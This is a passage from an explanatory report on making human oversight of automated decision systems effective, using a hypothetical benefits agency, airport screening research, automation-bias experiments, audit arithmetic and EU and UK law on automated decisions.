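The agency can fairly hold its official to that standard only if it gives her a job that a person can keep doing well. Most of the remedies researchers have tested target one failure, such as a strict criterion or a habit of not looking, and do little about the others. Much of the workplace evidence comes from airport security officers, who also search all day for things that are almost never there.

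### Planted errors

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of cabin bags and decide which bags need a search by hand. Because passengers rarely carry bombs or guns, many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener finds out immediately whether she caught it. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports that airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags. They hope to counter the prevalence effect by making targets more common, and they also get a hit rate for each screener. At many airports, EU rules require screeners with a low hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to the job, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

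The benefits agency could do something similar by adding 200 fictitious, wrongly decided claims to the month's 10,000. About 2% of the decisions the official reviews would then be wrong, up from 0.1%. If her d′ is 2 and she treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, her best criterion falls from 4.45 to 2.93. Her hit rate rises from about 0.7% to about 18%, and she raises about 17 false alarms a month. Each month she would catch about 35 of the planted errors and nearly two of the ten real ones, compared with one real error about every 14 months before.

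With the planted errors, there are 21 times as many errors as before, which lowers her criterion for flagging a decision exactly as much as persuading her that a miss is 21 times as bad as a false alarm. The agency gets about ten false alarms for each extra real error she catches, so it should plant errors only if it thinks catching that error is worth the false alarms. Her flags should also lead to a second review, because if each flag automatically reversed the model's decision, she would make 17 correct decisions wrong while correcting only two errors.

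People seem to adjust more to what they experience than to what they are told, so telling a monitor to be more suspicious may not be enough. In one of Buser's experiments, professional screeners knew in advance whether an eighth or half of the images would contain a threat, but how readily they reported one still took about 20 minutes of screening to settle.

The calculation assumes that planted errors resemble real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested how much this matters. Students searched for a T among Ls, or for either a T or an O among similar letters, with each target present in 10% of ordinary searches. In one block, the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches that always contained a target, and usually showed participants afterwards where it was. Participants found more of the ordinary targets in all four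 experiments, with no measurable increase in false alarms. In the last experiment, their hit rate rose from 69% to 74%. But when all the planted targets were the same letter, participants got no better at finding the other.

Eye tracking suggested that this happened because participants looked first at shapes resembling the target the researchers had planted most often. They didn't inspect more of the display, and they weren't measurably readier to identify a shape as a target once they had looked at it. In the calculation, by contrast, the official catches more errors because she needs less evidence, so the 18% is a guide to what an ideal monitor would do, not a forecast. Planting the wrong errors could also misdirect her. If all 200 were misread payslips, she might go straight to the payslip and overlook a mistake in the number of children. The agency would have to plant many kinds of error,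 and it can only plant kinds it already knows about.

Planted targets still look better than most of the alternatives. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, including showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. One team eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target, but at an airport this method would flag an item in every bag. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target.

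Public evidence from working airports is limited because performance data from these systems are classified. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with airports that did not, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. Buser analysed four years of records from one European airport, including 1,194 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle a weapon through. Screeners who caught more projected threats were also more likely to catch the real objects. On average, screeners caught 79.5% of the real objects, a lower rate than for projected ones.

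Some projected threats may be easier to find because they look fake, but this seems to lower the miss rate only slightly. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images and found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had another 83 screeners search the same images and estimated that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% if every threat had lined up naturally with the objects around it. Fictitious benefit claims could also be easier to spot if, for example, every invented claimant had a round-number income.

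The agency's stronger reason to plant errors may be to measure how well the official catches them. Detecting a ten-point fall in the official's hit rate over a shift would take more than four years with natural errors alone, but two and a half months with 200 planted errors a month. The agency would have to change the planted files regularly, because people learn to recognise them. At the airport in Buser's study, 92 projected threats per screener were at first enough for a moderately reliable comparison of screeners, but four years later it took 205, probably because most screeners had become good at spotting them.

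The official would need about 17 hours a month to read the planted files, at five minutes each. Someone would also have to write the files and make sure none triggered a payment.

### Breaks, rotation and feedback

Planted errors do not help an official whose mind has wandered, and the usual remedy is a break. EU rules let airport screeners look at X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, after which they rest for ten minutes or move to another post. Buser, who believes the limit came from the laboratory vigilance research that began with Mackworth's clock, tested it on working screeners.

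In a laboratory study, 71 professional screeners inspected bags for an hour. Some took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, while the rest worked straight through. The breaks made no measurable difference to detection, and sensitivity did not fall in either group. But the screeners without breaks reported more distress, which might affect their work over months, and a one-hour test is too short to measure that.

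Buser then ran a four-month study at an airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired. They stopped after about 35 minutes on average. Their hit rate for projected threats fell during a session only when they were checking many images a minute. Meuter and Lacherez had found the same pattern at another airport in 2016, with a drop of two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes. Buser's study supports letting people work for 30 or 40 minutes and choose when to stop. It is much weaker evidence that an employer could safely require a full hour, because the data from later in the hour come mostly from screeners who felt able to continue.

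Both airport studies suggest paying attention to the pace of work. If the agency's official took ten minutes off in every hour, she would get through about 14 fewer of her 84 files a day. The break may be worth it for her own sake, but it could do more harm than good if her manager expects her to make up those files by reading faster.

Rotation is harder to assess. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that organisations rotate the people who oversee AI agents, train them to recognise fatigue and build points of friction into the software. These proposals are reasonable and draw on research on automation, but the paper does not test them. Airports combine rotation with breaks, so the screening studies can't isolate the effect of moving to a different task. Two officials who swapped between monitoring and ordinary casework would at least keep up their knowledge of both.

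The official also rarely learns what she missed, which feedback is meant to fix. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision can make people even stricter, but threat image projection gives feedback only about threats.

In their last experiment, Becker and colleagues gave feedback on planted targets to one of two groups. The planted targets helped both groups. People who got feedback found 75% of ordinary targets and the others found 68%. But the gap was not reliably smaller in the block without planted targets, when neither group got feedback, so some of it may have come from differences between the people in each group. The agency would be sensible to tell its official straight away when she misses a planted error, and to show her every refusal that a claimant overturns on appeal. It should not send her a daily message confirming that 499 of 500 decisions were fine.

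### Returning to manual work and practising on failures

Officials who have stopped opening files because the model always seems right might start checking again if they had to do the automated task themselves for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this approach in a flight simulation, reported in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants flew three half-hour sessions while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and sometimes failed. Halfway through the second session, one group had to watch the gauges by hand for ten minutes before the routine took over again. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly had to take over the gauges. The remaining participants kept the automation throughout.

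Everyone was poor at catching the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. Both groups that then did the task by hand for ten minutes caught significantly more afterwards. That is a large improvement for ten minutes of work, and it is consistent with the idea that people monitor a task better when they have recently done it. But the experiment tested people's attention in a simulator for under an hour afterwards. It does not establish how often someone would have to work by hand to keep a professional skill over several years.

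The agency could ask its official to decide 50 claims a month from the original documents, which would take 25 hours at half an hour each. If caseworkers get 3% of claims wrong, this would produce one or two wrong decisions a month, whereas the model would make about one every 20 months on the same number of claims. The agency could avoid most of this harm by running the model on the same claims and having a colleague settle any disagreement before a decision takes effect.

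Training can also let people see the automation fail before they depend on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in their 2008 experiment with the simulated life-support system. Some participants saw the software give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. But seeing failures did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis, and with 24 participants the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

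Courses about AI may be less effective than practice with cases where the AI fails. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. The 44 physicians in the trial took a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers, then worked through six written cases. In one, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested a different disease and cited a test result the physicians had not been given. Physicians whose AI advice contained three planted errors of this kind scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was all accurate.

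Because every physician took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But a sizeable effect remained after 20 hours of instruction, so the agency should not count on an afternoon's workshop. It could instead train the official on old claims where the model is known to have made mistakes, and repeat the exercise after each update with errors from the new version.

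### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A popular remedy for automation bias is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This takes longer because they have to do the whole task themselves, but it gives them regular practice.

The best-known evidence in favour is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment with 199 people. It tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion about food: answering first, waiting for the suggestion, or having to ask for it. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that showed the suggestion with an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least. A 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues also reduced over-reliance by showing people only part of the AI's explanation.

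A randomised trial with physicians found no such benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were given suggestions from an AI system and told it had been 96% accurate in testing. The researchers had edited the suggestions to simulate a malfunction, so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, and none of the last ten. Half the physicians saw each suggestion before answering, while the other half answered first and could then change their answer.

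Accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion did worse on the last ten than those who saw it first (52% against 65%), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The physicians who answered first had not become worse at hearing murmurs, since their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. They lost accuracy when they changed those answers. When an AI's suggestions are always wrong, they differ only from correct first answers, so a physician who switches to some of them can only do worse.

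The physicians who answered first also lost confidence in their initial diagnoses before they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to blame their own hearing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 18 did when the researchers asked about changes.

The heart-sound trial contradicts the earlier experiments less directly than it may appear to. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three designs, only one of which required an answer first, and compared them with showing an explanation. Their participants were choosing ingredients for a meal and had less reason than the physicians to think that the AI knew better. In the heart-sound trial, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases, which seldom happens in real systems, and the researchers paired each of the last ten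 recordings with a picture of a different sound. With 24 physicians in each group, the 12-point gap at the end is weak evidence that answering first does harm. The trial is better evidence that answering first is an unreliable safeguard when people have been told the AI is excellent and have no other evidence to rely on. The benefits official, who can point to a payslip, should find it easier to stand by her answer.

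An organisation can also use the first answers to detect a broken AI without relying on anyone's confidence. Suppose physicians working alone are right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Their answers will differ from the AI's on about 30% of recordings if the AI is 90% accurate, and on 75% if it is always wrong. A colleague who counted the disagreements could detect the failure even if none of the physicians had noticed it.

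Counting disagreements is much less effective at detecting a small change in a very accurate system. If the agency's official gets 3% of claims wrong when deciding on her own, she will disagree with the model on about 3.1% of claims in a normal month and 3.5% after an update that makes five times as many errors. Almost all the disagreements would come from her mistakes. The agency would need someone to determine who was right in each case before it could learn much about the model.

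### Sending only uncertain cases to people

All of these remedies take time, so many organisations would prefer to show people only the decisions that need human review. In selective referral, the model decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. This targets the rarity of errors, because errors are more common among the referred cases.

Suppose the official reads only the 500 claims on which the model is least certain, and these contain seven of the month's ten errors. She needs about 42 hours instead of 833, and 1.4% of the decisions she sees are wrong instead of 0.1%. This is a big improvement for the people affected by those seven errors. But nobody reads the other 9,500 claims, so the three errors among them go through.

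Better probabilities would not remove those three errors. Even a perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose stated probabilities match real frequencies, would get about three of the 9,500 decisions wrong if it gave each a 99.97% chance of being right. The agency could use those probabilities to estimate how many of the confident decisions are wrong, but not to identify which ones.

A worse problem arises when the mistake makes the case look clear. For example, the model might read a monthly income of £900 as a weekly one. The claimant would then seem to earn far more than the limit, and the model would refuse her claim with near certainty. If a faulty update causes 40 errors of this kind, the model will refer none of them to the official. She will still see the usual 500 borderline claims with the usual seven errors, and will have no reason to think that the total number of errors has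 risen from 10 to 50.

Selective referral is still a sensible way to allocate a person's time, as long as the agency does not assume that a decision is right because it was not referred. The agency needs another way to check the high-confidence decisions that are not referred. Ordinary software can catch a few of the mistakes among them, for instance by comparing each income with last year's tax record. Someone also has to review decisions chosen at random to find mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

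### Sampling audits

In a sampling audit, people examine a random selection of decisions after the system has made them, so the choice of cases doesn't depend on the model's confidence or on what an official happens to notice. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by Price for regulators to approve some medical AI systems on the basis of tests with minimal clinician oversight. Experts would then spot-check the systems or audit random samples over time. Part of the appeal is that such systems would depend less on overworked clinicians.

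The difficulty is the number of decisions that auditors have to read. If each decision has a probability *p* of being wrong, and auditors recognise a share *r* of the wrong ones, the chance that a sample of *n* decisions reveals at least one error is

1 − (1 − *rp*)^*n*

If 0.1% of decisions are wrong and auditors recognise every error, the agency must sample about 2,994 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If auditors recognise only half the errors, it must sample about 5,990. At five minutes per decision, the audit would take about 250 hours in the first case and 499 in the second, and auditors might well find only one error.

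An audit takes less work when it only has to detect that the system has got worse. Say the agency audits 1,000 random decisions a month, which takes 83 hours, and investigates whenever it finds four or more errors. In a normal month it expects to find one, and it would start a needless investigation about once in four years. If an update raises the model's errors from 10 a month to 50, the audit has about a 73% chance of finding four or more in the first month. If the auditors recognise only half the errors, the chance drops to 24%. The agency should therefore plant errors in the audit sample too, to measure how many its auditors catch, and give the auditors the original documents without the model's answer.

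Knowing where errors are likely helps even more. In the example where all ten errors fell among 200 claims from people with irregular incomes, auditors would need to check only 59 of those claims for a 95% chance of finding an error. An agency could draw part of its audit sample from groups like this and choose the rest at random, in case the next fault appears elsewhere.

Audits come too late to help most individuals. A sample of 1,000 includes, on average, one of the month's ten wrong decisions, and that claimant may already have missed her rent by the time the auditors find the error. The other nine people get no help unless the auditors work out what went wrong. If the model treated a monthly income as weekly, the agency can search its records for every claim with the same pattern and reopen them all. It can then correct the model, which the official's careful reading would not do.

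### Connecting the monitor to the design

For audits to lead to a correction, their results have to reach someone who can change the system. The three layers that Gaube and colleagues describe give the agency a way to divide up the work:

| Layer | Who at the agency | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The official | One claim, before the decision takes effect | Hold or reverse it |
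| Systemic | Data scientists and the head of benefits | Audit results, disagreements, hit rates on planted errors | Retrain the model, block some claims from it, change the official's workload |
| Compliance | An officer outside the project | Complaints, appeals and audit reports | Order retraining or suspend the model |

Each layer can deal with problems that the others can't. Only the official can help a claimant before the rent is due. The data scientists can see patterns in a month's totals, but they might put off an awkward correction if nobody outside the project could insist on it. Based on the heart-sound trial, Schlicker and colleagues similarly think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to spot a malfunction, because they can track changes across many patients.

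Gaube and colleagues also insist that oversight has to be deliberate, with named people who have the training and time for it. At the agency, that means deciding beforehand what happens when an audit finds four errors. The head of benefits could agree that the model will stop issuing refusals that day and that caseworkers will take them over until someone finds the cause. Without such a rule, the agency may not act on the auditors' report until the next monthly meeting, after the model has made another 10,000 decisions.

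Suppose the audit finds four refusals where the model read a monthly income as weekly. All four claims included a payslip that a large employer had just redesigned. The compliance officer confirms that refusals have stopped, and the agency finds and reopens 36 more claims with the same payslip. The data scientists add examples of the payslip to the training data and to the tests that every later version must pass. The official who signs releases then decides whether to approve the update. Some of the next month's planted errors use the new payslip, so the person monitoring the claims will have seen the mistake if it happens again.

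## How law tests whether human control is real

The agency chose these safeguards for itself, and they don't necessarily satisfy the law. The main test under European data protection law is whether a person took a real part in an individual decision. Under the human-oversight rules in the EU AI Act, the test is whether a system's provider built it so that people could oversee it. Neither law requires anyone to measure how many wrong decisions the overseer catches.

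### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

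Refusing a benefit has legal effects, so whether Article 22 applies depends on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the European guidelines, under which organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must be competent, have the authority to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

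This test is a poor fit with the design-cycle standard. The agency's official can read 84 of the model's 500 decisions a day. No one is involved in the other 416 before they take effect, so they are solely automated, however carefully the agency chose the target, tested the model and audited the results. In effect, Article 22 requires either a human in the loop or a legal exception. An agency that relied on the 2019 definition of human-on-the-loop would probably need a law authorising its automated refusals, because a claimant who needs the money can hardly consent freely.

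Some of the Dutch regulator's work on Article 22 also covers system design. In October 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised on software that selects people for closer checks. Organisations may use it without a specific law if a person then makes a meaningful assessment, but they must first examine and address the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter to the Dutch tax authority, repeats these conditions. Examining the risk of discrimination matters because a caseworker who sees only the selected cases cannot tell whether the software selects too many people from one group.

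Article 22 can apply even when a person signs off on the decision. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts, argued that the banks using its scores made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a score can itself be the automated decision. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, this applies when the decision on a person's application depends mainly on the score, even if a human takes the final decision.

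The Court wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, an applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a score it had not calculated, while SCHUFA would owe her no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The ruling can therefore apply to a vendor that made the design choices. If the agency's caseworkers simply adopted a purchased model's scores, the vendor might be making automated decisions about claimants.

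It is hard to prove from records how heavily people rely on a model's score. If a benefits model is nearly always right, caseworkers who decide every claim without seeing its score and get 3% wrong will still agree with it about 97% of the time. A caseworker who agrees 99% of the time might be copying the model or might be better at the job than her colleagues. The agency could find out by planting some wrong scores and checking whether she follows them.

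### Uber's automatic deactivations

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is the Dutch regulator's €824,990,000 fine against Uber over drivers who lost access to its app. Reuters reviewed the decision, which is dated 17 August 2026. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the case covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended some drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The regulator found that the systems also deactivated some drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently.

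CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that received the original complaint, explains that these counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivation and says the fraud suspensions were usually brief. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

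Uber is appealing, and the fine may be overturned. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40% of the value of announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

Even if the courts uphold it, the decision will not show organisations how much human involvement is enough, because the regulator found no human involvement. An earlier case against Uber is more useful. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that in April 2023 the court rejected the company's reliance on a human in the loop, finding on the facts that the reviews were only "a symbolic act". An agency in the same position would need to show what its officials had looked at and what they had changed, not just that it had a review team.

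In the 2026 collective action *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), the claimants allege that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software decides which driver gets a ride, and that no exception applies. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has already found that several automated processes on the Uber and Ola platforms, including assigning rides, count as automated decisions. If the claimants also show that no exception applies, Uber could hardly comply by having a person approve every offer while the passenger waited.

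Article 22 may also change. PPC Land describes a European Commission proposal from November 2025 that would turn the right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal would also state that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. More systems could then operate without a person in every decision cycle, and claimants would depend more on safeguards that apply after a decision.

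### The UK's Article 22C

The UK relies mainly on safeguards that apply after a decision has been made. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) explains that Article 22C of the UK GDPR has applied since 5 February 2026 to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. People have the right to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These rights give them a way to correct a decision, but don't require anyone to monitor the model or examine its design.

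The safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. A claimant could therefore lose rights when the agency adds a person to the process. Suppose an official spends 30 seconds on each of the 10,000 claims, or about 83 hours a month. If a court accepted this as meaningful involvement, claimants would lose their Article 22C right to have someone look at their case properly, though they might still appeal under benefits law. Huq also considers the *Tameside* duty, which requires officials under public law to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision.

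### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act covers some of what data protection law leaves out. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider (here the vendor) from the deployer (the agency).

| Clause | What it requires | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The provider designs the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | The vendor supplies a screen on which the official can examine a claim |
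| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | The official looks out for discriminatory refusals |
| 14(3) | Measures match the risk, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in before sale where technically feasible, specifies measures for the deployer to take, or does both | The vendor builds a hold button and tells the agency which claims a caseworker should check |
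| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The official knows that the model does badly on irregular incomes |
| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | The vendor's instructions warn her about it |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | She knows what a probability of 0.3 means |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can overrule a refusal |
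| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | She can halt refusals while caseworkers take over |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Does not apply to benefit claims |

The five abilities in 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system need not provide all of them to the same degree. But the article fixes the main omission in the 2019 definition, which gave the monitor no power to stop anything. Another part of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds that an override gives little assurance if people don't understand it, their organisation discourages its use or they have no time to use it.

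Article 14 addresses the design half of the standard by requiring the provider to plan for oversight before sale. But it covers the tools for oversight and does not give the agency's staff the power to change the model's target or training data. A vendor could provide a well-designed button for putting decisions on hold even if the model predicts the wrong thing.

The most specific requirement is the two-person rule, which covers systems such as facial recognition that identify people at a distance. EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. If two people each accepted 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, they would both accept only 4%. The figure would be higher if the same blurred photograph misled them both. The possible exemption for policing is a significant weakness, because London police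 officers overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition in a study cited by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

Article 14 does not require an organisation to measure its overseers' hit rate or false alarm rate, plant errors to test them, limit their workloads or show that oversight improves decisions. The official who catches one error every 14 months could meet every part of 14(4) if she understood the model and had a working stop button. Providers must declare their system's accuracy, but not the combined accuracy of the system and its overseer.

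Information also sometimes helps less than clauses on awareness and interpretation imply. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU institutions' data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. They chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An interface that helps an official interpret a system's output can therefore also make her more likely to accept a mistake.

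Legislators have also postponed these duties. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Regulators' practical tests

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has published more detailed advice in a report. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. These definitions are stricter than the guidelines under Article 22, because an official with full authority who reads every file but catches no errors would meet neither one. But the report does not interpret the law, so an organisation whose oversight falls short of its definitions has not necessarily broken the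 law.

In May 2026 the same supervisor published EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions to assess themselves. It overlaps with the Dutch draft but is more specific about measurement:

| | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewers can overrule the algorithm without punishment for a mistake | Operators can also pause the whole system without reprisal |
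| Time | Enough for the decision, with no fixed figure | A maximum workload for each shift, and no other tasks during oversight |
| Independent judgement | Reviewers sometimes decide before they see the output, or without it | Organisations periodically test operators without the system |
| Planted errors | "Mystery shopping" with misleading data or outputs | Simulated anomalies, with accuracy and speed recorded |
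| Other measures | Override rates, complaints and objections | Error detection rate, override frequency and a sample of logs, for example 10% |
| Design | Reviewers help design the process and test it before launch | Organisations revisit oversight after each update and use feedback from affected people |

Both regulators recognise that people may hesitate to use the authority they have. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. The EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The Dutch draft adds that the advisers' handbook said the system would record every change, and that during the pilot a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would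 have to "explain themselves".

An organisation could respond to such a case by tracking how often its reviewers overrule the system. The Dutch draft treats this rate as a starting point for further investigation, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the final guidance of July 2025 also includes it. But the rate doesn't show whether the reviewers' changes are correct. If the system makes ten errors in 10,000 decisions and the official overrules ten decisions, she may have corrected every error or reversed ten correct decisions. If she overruled 100, she would appear more involved, but at least 90 of her changes would be wrong.

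The EDPS checklist makes the override rate even harder to interpret, because it treats frequent intervention as a sign that a system was unfit to launch. This is sensible advice about the system, but an agency under pressure to show that its reviewers are independent and its model is sound could not tell from the override rate alone whether either is true. The error detection rate is much more informative. The agency could estimate it within a month by planting errors, and of all the measures in the two documents, it seems the one most worth making compulsory.

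In a September 2026 report quoted by Crick, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. It said a reviewer should have enough information and independence to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system. This is close to the Dutch regulator's test, and neither sets a threshold for how often the reviewer must be right.

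The committee focuses more than the two regulators on who controls the design. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations are often less able to find and prevent problems. It recommends an AI Bill and a new regulator. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, wants rules to cover the whole supply chain and life cycle, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026). Privacy International notes in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

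### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks better checklists would not solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that they assign people tasks that, on the available evidence, people cannot do reliably. The policies can also make flawed or controversial systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer doubts about its model by pointing to the official who checks it. That official can become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame if the model fails.

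Australia's Robodebt scheme, which EDPS describes, supports his concern. From 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking these, but many processed them without proper review because management wanted a high volume. The review requirement therefore did little to protect recipients, although someone who read only the written procedure could have believed that people controlled the system.

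Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision in question and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, under Green's proposal. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. The proposal covers both parts of the design-cycle standard, design and monitoring, because the agency could not use a promise of monitoring to excuse a poor design.

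Testing human review by random assignment would be demanding for a system that rarely makes errors. Suppose an agency sent a random half of its claims to human review, and review halved the number of wrong decisions. The agency would need about 94,000 claims, more than nine months' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and auditors would have to establish the right answer in every one. If it instead planted 200 errors, it could estimate in a month what share of them the reviewing official caught, to within about seven percentage points. That would not show how well she handled kinds of error nobody had thought to plant, but it would be far better evidence than most agencies have.

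### Whether review reduces discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human review corrects biased recommendations. According to the EDPS's summary, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, along with interviews and workshops. Some participants received AI recommendations and others did not. The researchers used two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias.

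Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company stated those interests or only implied them. If reviewers accept both kinds of recommendation equally often, an employer can reduce discrimination more by choosing a fairer system than by adding a reviewer to a biased one.

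This is substantial evidence against relying on review alone, since it comes from a large number of professionals. But reviewers can sometimes help. The call workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow risk scores that were wrong, probably because they had their own information about each family. Discrimination is harder to recognise in a single file, as with the health-care algorithm, so the employer would need to compare outcomes across groups. It would also have to tell its staff what to do when fairness and profit conflict.

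### Reasons to keep a duty of human review

Defenders of human review can accept these results and still want a person involved, because a reviewer who fails to improve accuracy might still serve another purpose. Crick cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who distinguish several roles for humans in automated systems, including justifying decisions, taking responsibility for them and slowing them down.

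The Dutch regulator argues that a person can notice what makes a case different from the general patterns an algorithm applies. In one of its draft's examples, software flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. The regulator also thinks human discretion may protect people's dignity, though it acknowledges that reviewers have biases of their own.

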